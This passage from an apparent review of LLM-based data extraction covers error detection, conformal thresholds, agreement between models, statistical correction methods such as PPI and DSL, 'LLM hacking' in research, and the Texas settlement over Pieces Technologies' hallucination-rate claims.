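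Kumar, who works for the software company Perfios, then trained a classifier that reached 92.8%. It combined the token probabilities with the quality of the scan, the certainty of the character recognition and a comparison of two readings. The model produced one reading when prompted for each field separately and the other when prompted to list whatever values it found in the document. Of the highest-scoring values, 99.1% were right. The test covered only 267 fields, and training the classifier took 1,072 labelled examples.

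Kumar argues that token probabilities fail because many errors begin in the scan, and a model can copy a garbled number with great confidence. That explanation is incomplete, because a classifier trained only on token probabilities and their spread reached 88.0%. The probabilities therefore contained much more information than their average did.

Calibration also varies between types of document. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) found that GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, was mostly underconfident on official drug labels and overconfident on radiology reports. A confidence threshold chosen on drug labels would therefore let through too many errors on radiology reports.

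### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction and conformal risk control are designed to limit errors, for example to at most 10% of accepted values. The user compares a sample of extracted values with reference answers, finds the lowest acceptance threshold at which the sample meets the target, and applies that threshold to new values.

Shrestha and Kim tried this on 100 radiology reports. They used half of the extracted values to set the threshold and the other half to test it.

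| Promised maximum error | GPT-4.1: accepted | GPT-4.1: right among accepted | Llama 4 Maverick: accepted | Llama 4 Maverick: right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | – | None | – |
| 10% | 44.5% | 87.6% | 82.4% | 87.0% |
| 15% | 61.7% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 84.9% |
| 20% | 93.6% | 80.5% | 99.8% | 84.9% |

With a promise of at most 10% errors, 12.4% of GPT-4.1's accepted values and 13.0% of Llama's were wrong. A likely reason is that Shrestha and Kim chose the lowest threshold that met the target on their sample, without allowing for chance. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, adds a safety margin to the error rate in the sample. In its simplest form, the margin is

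margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of sampled values above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance that the promise fails. If δ is 10%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 values and 12.2 points for 100. With this formula, a sample of 100 can't support a promise of at most 10% errors even if every value in it is right. Other formulas need fewer values. At strict targets, the best one Kotte tested gave a guarantee in 80 of 716 set-ups, compared with 51 for the simplest.

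Kotte also gives the smallest share of answers that any method has to withhold:

minimum share withheld = (error rate − target) / (1 − target)

Suppose 240 of 1,000 values are wrong and the user wants no more than 10% of the accepted values to be wrong. A perfect score would rank all 760 right values above the wrong ones. The user could then accept those 760 and 84 wrong values, and withhold the other 156 (15.6%). Real scores do much worse. About 20% of GPT-4.1's values from the radiology reports were wrong, so with a perfect score, withholding 11% would have met the 10% target. The actual threshold withheld 55% and still missed the target.

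The guarantee holds only if new texts resemble those in the sample. Kotte tested this by setting thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. The guarantee failed in 14 of 16 cases. The tests used open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, but even with a better model, new texts would still have to resemble the sample. A hospital that sets a threshold on its own notes can't rely on it for another hospital's notes.

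The promised error rate is also an average, so individual fields can exceed it. On the drug labels, 97.7% of GPT-4.1's values were right according to another model, so all of them could be accepted under a 5% error limit. But only 74.3% of the values on use in children were right, and no threshold could bring the errors in that section below 5%. On the radiology reports, no threshold let either model meet a 10% error target for hedged findings, such as those worded "possibly representing".

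A limit on errors can apply to the money involved instead of the number of labels. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, used models to decide which grants to US universities were for research, based on the short descriptions in tax filings. One rule was meant to keep wrong labels below 5% of the dollars it accepted, and it accepted labels for 80% of the dollars that people hadn't reviewed. The same kind of rule for the number of descriptions accepted none, because people had reviewed a sample weighted towards large sums, which revealed too little about the many small grants.

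### Which checks catch which errors

Other checks compare an extracted value with the text, another answer or a person's judgement. The table shows four of these checks applied to possible errors in the invented note.

| Error | Search for the quotation | Second model | Repeated runs | Person who sees the value and its quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies: "none" | Caught, because there is no passage to quote | Caught if the other model returns null | Caught if the answer varies | Caught |
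| Own heart attack: "yes", quoting "MI at 60" | Missed | Caught if the other model connects "MI" with "Father" | Caught if the answer varies | Missed unless the person reads the words before the quotation |
| Reason for stopping: null | Missed | Caught if the other model finds "dizzy" | Caught if any run finds it | Missed |
| Dose: "2.5 mg", after a bad scan of "25 mg" | Missed | Missed if both models receive the same text | Missed | Missed unless the person sees the original page |

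### Quotations

A quotation check requires the model to copy the passage that supports each value. A program then searches the text for that passage and rejects the value if the passage isn't there. This takes little computation and catches cases where the model made up both the value and the passage.

A genuine quotation may still not support the extracted value. In the materials science study, 473 of 475 values in the final dataset had a matching quotation, but only 95.3% of the 169 numbers followed correctly from their quotations, so about eight were wrong. In 30 cases (5.7%), the model had marked a value as reported while quoting a passage in which the authors explained that they had not reported it. The researchers added another check that compared the values with the evidence, and it caught numbers that came from the model's training.

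Checking whether a quotation supports a value takes judgement. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) uses a language model for this check. The model receives a clinical claim and a quotation from a guideline, and must assess the claim using only the quotation. If the choice between two verdicts is unclear, it must choose the less favourable one. This rule would reject "MI at 60" in the invented note as evidence that the patient had a heart attack, because the quotation doesn't identify who had it.

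A program that searches the source text for each quotation can also reject correct values. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four open models look for loan conditions in US companies' annual reports. One report required the company to earn at least twice its interest costs. All four models found this condition, but the sentence ran across a page break, and their quotations left out the page number and header that interrupted it. The program couldn't find the quotations in the text, so it deleted all four answers.

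### A second model

If two models each get 5% of answers wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25%. Comparing their answers would then catch nearly every error. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports a result close to this ideal, with invented values falling from about 2.5% to 0.25% when GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus had to agree.

Newer models shared many more errors in a test on knee surgery studies. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 fields from each of eight studies on repeat ligament operations in young patients, at a total cost of $3.22. A surgical resident graded each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

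| | Gemini correct | Gemini partially correct | Gemini incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT correct | 315 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT partially correct | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT incorrect | 9 | 1 | 15 |

The abstract reports that at least one model was fully correct in 365 of the 384 fields (95.1%), but the table gives 339 (88.3%), and the paper's counts for each group of fields also add up to 339. Neither model was fully correct in the other 45 fields. GPT fell short in 56 fields and Gemini in 58, so if their errors were independent, both would have fallen short in only eight or nine.

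The two models received the same grade in 358 fields, and in 43 of those both answers were faulty. If the two faulty answers matched every time, and a person reviewed only the 26 fields where the grades differed and corrected every error there, the share of fully correct fields would rise from about 85% for either model alone to 89%. The gain could be larger, because the models may have been wrong in different ways in some of the 43 fields, and comparing their answers would expose those errors too. The paper doesn't report how often that happened.

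Some of the shared faults may come from the grading. An answer counted as only partially correct if it gave an average without its range, or a count without a percentage. The resident had also helped make the reference answers and knew which answers came from the models.

Gun's study shows that agreement between models on a value is better evidence than agreement on a null. Of the 140 sampled reports in which all four models found a loan condition, 138 contained one. Where all four found none, an estimated 5.2% of reports did contain one (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%). The estimate falls to about 1% if only the plainest type of condition counts. To find the missed conditions, Gun had models from Anthropic and OpenAI read sampled reports in full, and settled their disagreements himself.

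The sample contained 16 such shared omissions. In five cases, the software that selects passages hadn't given the models the relevant text. In eight, the prompt didn't ask for that type of condition. In two, the limit was a formula, and the program counted only plain numbers. The last was the sentence that ran across a page break. None happened because the models simply overlooked a condition they had been asked to find, so a stronger model with the same prompt and passages would have missed most of these too. To catch such errors, the second model needs a different prompt and the full document.

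Models can also share errors of judgement. Koomullil had Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini judge whether each of 651 grant descriptions was about research, and compared their answers with human ones. All three disagreed with the human answer on 3.8% of the descriptions, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, though mostly on multiple-choice questions. So although better models may make fewer errors, comparing their answers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

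When models agree with one another and not with people, the people may be wrong. Three people labelled Koomullil's descriptions and initially agreed on 77% of them. All three models disagreed with one particular person on 59 descriptions, but on 47 of those at least one of the other two people had given the models' answer. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that labelled maths tutoring conversations had a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78 with one another and 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. The paper takes this as a sign of shared bias, but the two human raters had a kappa of only about 0.59 with each other before they discussed their answers, so the models matched the consensus about as well as the two people had matched each other.

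When nearly all their models disagreed with the published dataset they were using as a reference, Romanov and colleagues went back to the articles. They found that the dataset contained a wrong conversion factor, a wrong temperature and magnesium levels attached to the wrong measurements. Agreement among models is therefore a good reason to recheck a human answer, but the models' answers still need checking.

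### Repeated runs

Running the same model several times can reveal mistakes, but only those that vary from run to run. Romanov and colleagues ran each of their seven models five times on 18 articles. On average, 76.4% of the values were right every time, 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others, and 4.4% were wrong every time.

The table compares the average single run with a majority vote, which counts a value as right if at least three of the five runs got it right.

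| Model | Worst run | Best run | Average run | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 89.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 93.8% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.4% | 95.2% | 82.5% | 89.0% |

Voting helped the erratic model most and Gemini not at all. A single run can also be very misleading, since someone who tested Kimi once could have measured 95% or 78%. Romanov and colleagues used the models' ordinary websites, where the provider controls the settings, so variation may be smaller for users who can fix those settings. But it doesn't always disappear. When Simmons and colleagues set Llama 3 70B to be almost free of randomness, on average only about seven of ten runs gave the same answer, although some of the differences were only in wording.

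Disagreement between repeated extractions can indicate a missing value. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that repeated extractions agreed 94.1% of the time overall, but only 77.2% when the source paper didn't explicitly report the information. If five runs give three different stop dates, for example, the text may well not contain one.

Getting the same value on repeated runs is weaker evidence that the value is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 265,000 answers to exam questions, 50 per question from each set-up. Agreement among the 50 answers was weakly to moderately correlated with being right (0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which also repeated its wrong answers. Ding tested exam questions, but Kumar's weak result with five runs on invoices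 points the same way.

### Human review

People who check a model's output still leave errors in it. In the trial within six systematic reviews, checked extractions from a Claude model had 9.0% of items wrong, slightly fewer than people got wrong without a model. Vivekanantha and colleagues report that the assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. This is good evidence that a model and a reviewer can work faster than people alone without losing accuracy.

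Reviewers also change their minds. One of Koomullil's readers labelled 150 descriptions as "research", "not research" or "unclear", then labelled them again some weeks later without seeing the earlier answers. Only 75% got the same label both times. When a question is this open to interpretation, a single reviewer's correction may replace one defensible answer with another.

A reviewer can't notice that something is missing from the extracted values without knowing the source. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of written comments on summaries of patients' charts. They reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. They also caught a serious error in one summary, which described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when the chart had "moderate".

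A reviewer can estimate how many values are missing by reading a sample of documents in full, including some for which the model returned nothing, but the sample size limits what the reviewer can conclude. In 120 of Gun's sampled reports, all four models had found nothing. None of these reports contained a loan condition of the plainest type, but up to 3.0% of similar reports could still contain one.

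Reviewers find more omissions if they mainly sample documents that are likely to contain a value. Among the reports where all four models had found no loan condition, 11 of 60 with a loan contract attached contained one, compared with 5 of 120 without. None of the 40 reports in which the software had found no relevant passages contained a loan condition. Where the models disagreed, 48 of 60 reports contained one, so a reviewer with little time should start with the disagreements.

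## Using extracted data in statistics

A model can get nearly every record right and still give the wrong answer to a research question, because its errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 notes like the invented one about metoprolol and wants to know what share of the patients have had a heart attack. The true share is 10%. The model flags 90% of the patients who have had one (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who haven't (its specificity). The share it reports includes both the cases it catches and its false flags:

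observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

= 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135

Suppose a researcher uses a language model to estimate from the notes of 10,000 patients what share have had a heart attack, and the true share is 10%. The model misses 10% of the patients who have had one and wrongly flags 5% of those who haven't. It classifies 94.5% of patients correctly, but the researcher would report 13.5% instead of 10%. Nine times as many patients have not had a heart attack, so there are 450 false flags and only 100 missed cases. With a million notes and the same error rates, the estimate would still be about 13.5%.

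Someone who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.10

But this only works if the rates are right for these notes. If the researcher took a specificity of 98% from a study at another hospital, the formula would give 13.1%, and the correction would remove almost none of the error.

### False differences between groups

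When a model makes errors at the same rates in two groups, the measured difference between the groups is smaller than the true one. For example, true shares of 10% and 20% could appear as 13.5% and 22%, so a 10-point difference would look like 8.5 points.

When error rates differ between groups, extraction can produce a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose 10% of patients at each of two hospitals have had a heart attack. Doctors at hospital A mention relatives' illnesses in passing, as in the invented note, while those at hospital B put them under a heading. The model's sensitivity is 90% at both hospitals, but its specificity is 95% at A and 98% at B. The extracted data would then show heart attacks in 13.5% of patients at A and 10.8% at B.

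| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 10% |
| Model's accuracy | 94.5% | 97.2% |
| Observed share | 13.5% | 10.8% |

More data makes a false difference look more certain. A gap of 2.7 points could easily be due to chance with 200 notes from each hospital, but with 10,000 from each, a standard test would put the probability of such a gap arising by chance well below one in a million.

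*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patients who took either a new antibiotic or a standard drug. The antibiotic multiplied the odds of a reaction, such as a rash, by 2.7. Three imaginary annotators then labelled the patients' notes.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Reactions missed, antibiotic | Reactions missed, standard drug | Estimated odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
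| 1 (random errors) | 85.0% | 15% | 15% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 93.6% | 25% | 1% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 93.8% | 3% | 30% | 4.2 |

In Yang and Wang's simulation, the least accurate annotator's labels produced the estimate closest to the true value. They chose the error rates themselves, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often.

They also repeated two published studies with labels from eight open models from 2024 and 2025. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, which had found an effect of 0.44 using essay scores from trained people. Labels from all eight models gave a positive effect, but it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Gemma 3 27B came closest to the original effect, although gpt-oss-120b had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.73, compared with 0.65 for Gemma).

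The second study had found that Russian state television linked officials to good economic news more often than to bad. Two of the eight models gave the opposite result. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, disagreed on half of the news fragments with gpt-oss-120b, which supported the original finding. So much disagreement suggests that the models applied different definitions, so a clearer definition might have brought their results closer together.

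### LLM hacking

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Trying many analyses and reporting only one that passes this threshold is called p-hacking. By analogy, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings. The term covers honest choices as well as deliberate manipulation.

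One study used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets. It then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, the study ran the same regression with human labels and with a model's labels. It counted the model's conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

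| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. It ranged from 31% to 50% across models, and the smallest Llama model barely did better than random labels. The risk also varied by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65% with some models for tasks such as classifying political ideology. A high F1 did not guarantee a low risk, since one task had an F1 of 93% and a risk of 50%.

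Deliberately manipulating the results was easy. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Limiting the choice to the seven best models reduced this share to 69.7%.

Baumann and colleagues also found that agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk. This evidence is weak because they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Most of the tasks with an agreement score therefore had perfect agreement, so the scores varied too little to predict much. Agreement on the unfiltered texts might still be informative.

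In a blog post, *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card accepts that the choice of model can change results considerably but questions the study's headline figures. The study treats human labels as the truth, although a strong model may be more reliable than some crowd workers. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts automatically, for example by whether they contain a certain word, rather than from researchers' questions. That word may also influence the model's label.

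Card also objects to the significance threshold. If the p-value is 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's, the study counts this as a wrong conclusion even though the two estimates may be almost the same. This objection explains some of the errors, since the risk of a wrong conclusion approached 70% near the threshold, but not all of them, because errors were also common when the p-value was far from 0.05.

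### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have repeated the 37 tasks on models from 2026. The closest test is by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They ran 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026 on two questions with known answers, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings.

The first question was what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The answer is presumably zero, because the reviews predate public chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, labelled up to 13% of them as AI-written when it received them in batches. The five newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, never labelled more than 2% as AI-written.

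The second question was which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time, and Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect if a model chose it in at least 53 of 100 diaries. This happened in 44 of 184 usable runs. But a fair coin would land heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so these runs are weak evidence of hacking. Only two of them, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the 59 that a standard test would require.

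Thomas and colleagues suggest that researchers prevent manipulation by publishing their full procedure in advance and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In the diary task, 73% of the false effects disappeared with the next model. That is no better than chance, since 76% of all runs showed no false effect. In the peer-review task, 17 of 23 false effects disappeared, which is better support for the proposal. Neither task compares groups of texts, so the study doesn't show whether newer models still make different errors in different groups.

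### Correction with a checked sample

Researchers can correct a model's errors without knowing its sensitivity or specificity. They check a random sample of the notes, count each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, and measure how far the human answers differ from the model's:

corrected share = model's share in all notes + average of (human − model) in the sample

Suppose they check 400 of the 10,000 notes. By chance, 48 of those patients (12%) have had a heart attack, slightly more than the true rate of 10%. The model flags 43 of these 48 patients and 18 of the other 352, for a total of 61.

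- Human answers alone = 48 / 400 = 12%
- Average difference = (48 − 61) / 400 = −3.25 points
- Corrected share = 13.5% − 3.25 points = 10.25%

The corrected share is closer to the truth than the share from the human answers alone because it also uses the model's results for all notes. The model flagged 15.25% of the sample but only 13.5% of all notes, which suggests that heart attacks are overrepresented in the sample.

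The variance of the corrected share is roughly the variance of the human-minus-model difference across notes, divided by the number of checked notes. The model's share in all notes adds very little variance if the collection is large. With a good model, most of the differences are zero, so they vary less than the human answers do. With a poor model, they can vary more, and the corrected share is then less precise than the share calculated from the human answers alone.

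To avoid this, researchers can multiply the model's answers by a weight in both parts of the formula. A weight of 0 uses only the human sample, and a weight of 1 applies the full correction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) reports that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased, and that a suitable weight keeps its variance no higher than that of an estimate from the human sample alone.

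The table compares the model above with a weaker one that has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It gives 95% margins of error for 400 checked notes from a very large collection.

| Method | Model with 94.5% accuracy | Model with 89% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.5 points too high | 7 points too high |
| Human answers alone | ±2.9 points | ±2.9 points |
| Full correction | ±2.3 points | ±3.2 points |
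| Correction with the best weight | ±2.0 points | ±2.4 points |

With the best weight, the better model makes 400 human answers as informative as about 900.

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference (PPI), and the version with an adjustable weight PPI++. A related method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), comes from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It uses the checked texts to train a second, simpler model that predicts the human answer from the language model's answer and other known facts about the text. Each text then gets a corrected value:

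corrected value = prediction + (human − prediction) / probability of being checked

The second term applies only to checked texts. If each text has a 4% chance of being checked, every difference is multiplied by 25, because each checked text represents 25 texts. Researchers then use the corrected values in their regression, so the method can also remove false differences between groups, such as those between the two hospitals.

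DSL requires no assumptions about the model's errors, but researchers must know each text's probability of being checked. The guarantee no longer holds if they choose texts because they look odd. Checking texts until the result looks precise enough also invalidates ordinary margins of error, as *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out.

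### When correction beats the human sample alone

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that PPI++ estimates an average better than the human sample alone only if the model's answers correlate strongly enough with the human ones. For normally distributed data, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checked texts. That is 0.10 for 102 texts and 0.05 for 402, which most models should reach. But a correlation just above the minimum brings almost no benefit, and even a correlation of 0.3 reduces the variance by at most 9%. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), models' preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and PPI++ helped only marginally.

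In tests on real datasets, the methods have helped by varying amounts. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) tried PPI and DSL on four datasets with labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, both methods came closer to the result from labelling everything by hand than the expert sample alone did. DSL usually did better than PPI, but on a dataset of misinformation it did worse than the expert sample alone at every sample size. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

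Baumann and colleagues got a less favourable result. With 1,000 human labels alone, the risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than with any correction method. DSL reduced false differences but missed more real ones. Card found this surprising and suspects a few cases may have distorted the average. The scoring may also matter, because Baumann and colleagues counted results on the wrong side of the significance threshold, while Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far estimates were from the reference.

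The most recent test, *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026), used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the older Qwen3-32B on three datasets. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of the estimated group differences for two of the datasets. The human-labeled samples contained 300 comments and 450 protest reports. "Simple correction" is PPI with the full weight.

| Dataset and model | Human sample alone | Model alone | Simple correction | DSL |
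|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Hate speech, GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Protest types, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Protest types, GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.2 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.3 |

DSL was more accurate than the human sample for every model on all three datasets. The simple correction did no better than the human sample in these four cases, probably because it gave the models' errors too much weight. The correction's error fell when Wang and Li used the model's probability for each category instead of a single label, from 5.3 to 4.4 points for Claude Sonnet 5 on protest types.

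On protest types, the uncorrected labels gave better estimates than any correction did, because the models' bias happened to be smaller than the random error from a sample of 450. But a researcher who had only the models' labels couldn't have known this. On the third dataset, opinion in news sentences, the uncorrected labels from Qwen3-32B had an error of 12.3 points.

### Known and unknown errors

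For research, a less accurate extraction with a known error can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one with an unknown error. In the heart attack example, the model with 89% accuracy, combined with 400 checked notes, estimates the true share to within about 2.4 points. Without a checked sample, the estimate from the model with 94.5% accuracy is off by 3.5 points, and researchers can't detect this from the model's output.

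Knowing a model's accuracy isn't enough to correct a share calculated from its output. At 94.5% accuracy, the share would be 5.5 points too high if all the errors were false flags and 5.5 points too low if they were all missed cases. A comparison of two hospitals could be wrong by 11 points if one hospital's errors were all false flags and the other's were all missed cases.

Precision depends mainly on the number of texts checked, so a percentage is a poor guide to how many texts experts should label. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, recommend 5% to 10%. Five per cent of 1,000 notes is only 50, well below the 200 that Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues needed for stable results, while 5% of a million is 50,000, far more than most studies need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for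 calculating the number before a study begins.

The correction fixes the overall share but not the individual records. The researcher learns that about 10% of patients have had a heart attack, but still doesn't know which of the 1,350 flagged patients were flagged wrongly, so the list is no safer for decisions about individual patients. The method also treats the human answers as correct. If the people who check the sample mistake the father's heart attack for the patient's, the corrected share will include their error.

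## How accuracy claims are made and where they fail

Researchers need a sample of checked notes to correct for a model's errors, but people deciding whether to use a model often have only one published figure, such as "95% accurate". The table lists what an accuracy claim should state and shows how much each item can matter.

| What the claim should state | Example |
|---|---|
| The unit counted | GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right in short texts with personal details, but only 46% of whole texts |
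| The scoring rule | The best models in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* got about 55% of dates exactly right and about 85% right to within 30 days |
| The treatment of blanks and refusals | A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions and gets 665 right scores 95% on the questions it answered and 66.5% on all of them |
| The choice of documents | In the same cancer study, selecting reports by type and date cut the median patient's reports from 202 to 39 |
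| The mix of questions | In the cardiac registry study, accuracy was 96% on medications and events but 62% on timing |
| The model and its date | On tables of clinical trial visits, Claude Opus rose from 54.7% with the February 2026 version to 86.0% with the July version |
| Who measured it | LlamaIndex, Reducto and Extend each came first in a test that they ran or paid for |

The choice of documents can give a model help that it won't have in use. The cancer researchers sent the models only reports from 60 days before diagnosis to a year after it. They took the diagnosis date from the registry, although it was one of the values the models had to extract. This is fair for comparing models, but a hospital registering a new patient doesn't have the date yet. The researchers also scored only patients whose reports fitted within every model's input limit, which excluded the longest charts.

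Leaving a field blank can lower a model's score even when the source text doesn't contain the answer. When the reports didn't establish an exact date, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two gpt-oss models typically gave only the month or year. Sometimes they returned no value and explained that they lacked information. The study counted invalid and missing values as wrong, so these responses scored no better than an incorrect date.

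A complete accuracy claim takes only a few sentences, and for the cardiac registry it could read: "In a study published in August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 3.5 matched the abstractors' consensus on 89.6% of 4,214 answers about 25 patients at one hospital. Answers that contained the right value along with other text counted as correct. Abstractors had chosen which documents the models received. Carta Healthcare, which employs the abstractors, ran the study." It should also include the average if every question counts equally (84.0%) and if the rarer questions are left out (91.5%). Matheson and colleagues define accuracy as the share of given answers that were correct, but describe the 89.6% as covering all observations. The model declined only 1% of the time, so this discrepancy changes the figure by less than a percentage point, but it would matter a great deal for a model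 that declined 30% of the time.

### From a test score to reliance

People usually cite an accuracy figure to show that someone can rely on a model. The full argument has premises that they tend to leave out:

1. The model scored 95% on a test.
2. The test had correct reference answers and counted the errors that matter.
3. Our documents and questions resemble those in the test.
4. We will use the same system in the same way.
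5. We can catch the remaining errors or tolerate them.
6. Therefore we can rely on the model's answers.

An accuracy score may be partly luck. A model that gets 95 of 100 values right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 89% and 98%. The score is also likely to be too high if the developers refined their prompt on the test documents.

A test may count errors in a way that doesn't suit the intended use. For example, it may count an extracted date as correct if it falls within 30 days of the true date. That margin is acceptable for finding patients to invite to a trial, but in a study of how long patients wait for treatment, it could hide most of the delay.

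Outsiders find it hard to judge whether their documents resemble those in the test, because "clinical notes" can mean a one-page letter or a 3,000-page chart. Even when the documents are similar, people may use the system differently from how it was used in the test. The Home Office pilot, for instance, measured the benefit of asylum summaries that specialists had screened, but specialists no longer screen every summary.

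Whether people can tolerate the remaining errors depends on what they do with the output.

If the five premises are independent, someone who is 90% sure of each should be only 59% sure that all of them hold. A buyer can do much better by running the actual system on a random sample of their own documents, because they no longer have to assume that the documents and the system match those in someone else's test.

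### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff, announced in August that it had generated more than a million summaries. It gave its "severe hallucination rate" as less than 1 in 1,000, and its chief executive said it was on track for less than 1 in a million. The company later advertised a rate of less than 1 in 100,000.

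The Texas attorney general investigated this claim under the state's consumer protection law and announced a settlement on 18 September 2024. In its press release, the Texas Attorney General's Office (2024) called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending patient data to the company in real time.

The company denied any wrongdoing and told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It objected that the agreement concerned only how it reported the rate and didn't mention the safety of its products. It added that the industry has no common scale for the severity of hallucinations in such summaries. The settlement included no financial penalty. The attorney general's announcement gave no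 alternative estimate, so the case doesn't establish the true rate.

WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists the settlement's terms. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measurement of its generative AI's output, it must either explain what the measurement means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must not misrepresent its products' accuracy or its testing methods, and must tell customers about known limitations and harmful uses. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, also a law firm's publication, adds that customers must receive the documentation they need to watch for patterns of inaccuracy.

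Requiring a definition is sensible because the advertised rate, as the attorney general quoted it, gave no unit for the 100,000. If a summary has 20 sentences, one severe error per 100,000 sentences is one per 5,000 summaries. The rate also depends on what counts as severe, and Pieces used its own classification.

Other definitions can give very different rates. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of clinical notes in which clinicians found about one serious hallucination in every 155 sentences. That study covered different systems and used a different scale, so it doesn't disprove the company's figure.

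A hallucination rate may also leave out the most common errors. The medical reference service epocrates describes a pilot of AI-written summaries in which the most frequent problem was missing information (25%), while made-up content was rare (2%).

### How many checks a rare error requires

Suppose a company checks n summaries and finds no severe error. If the true error rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the company needs that probability to be no more than 5%:

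(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

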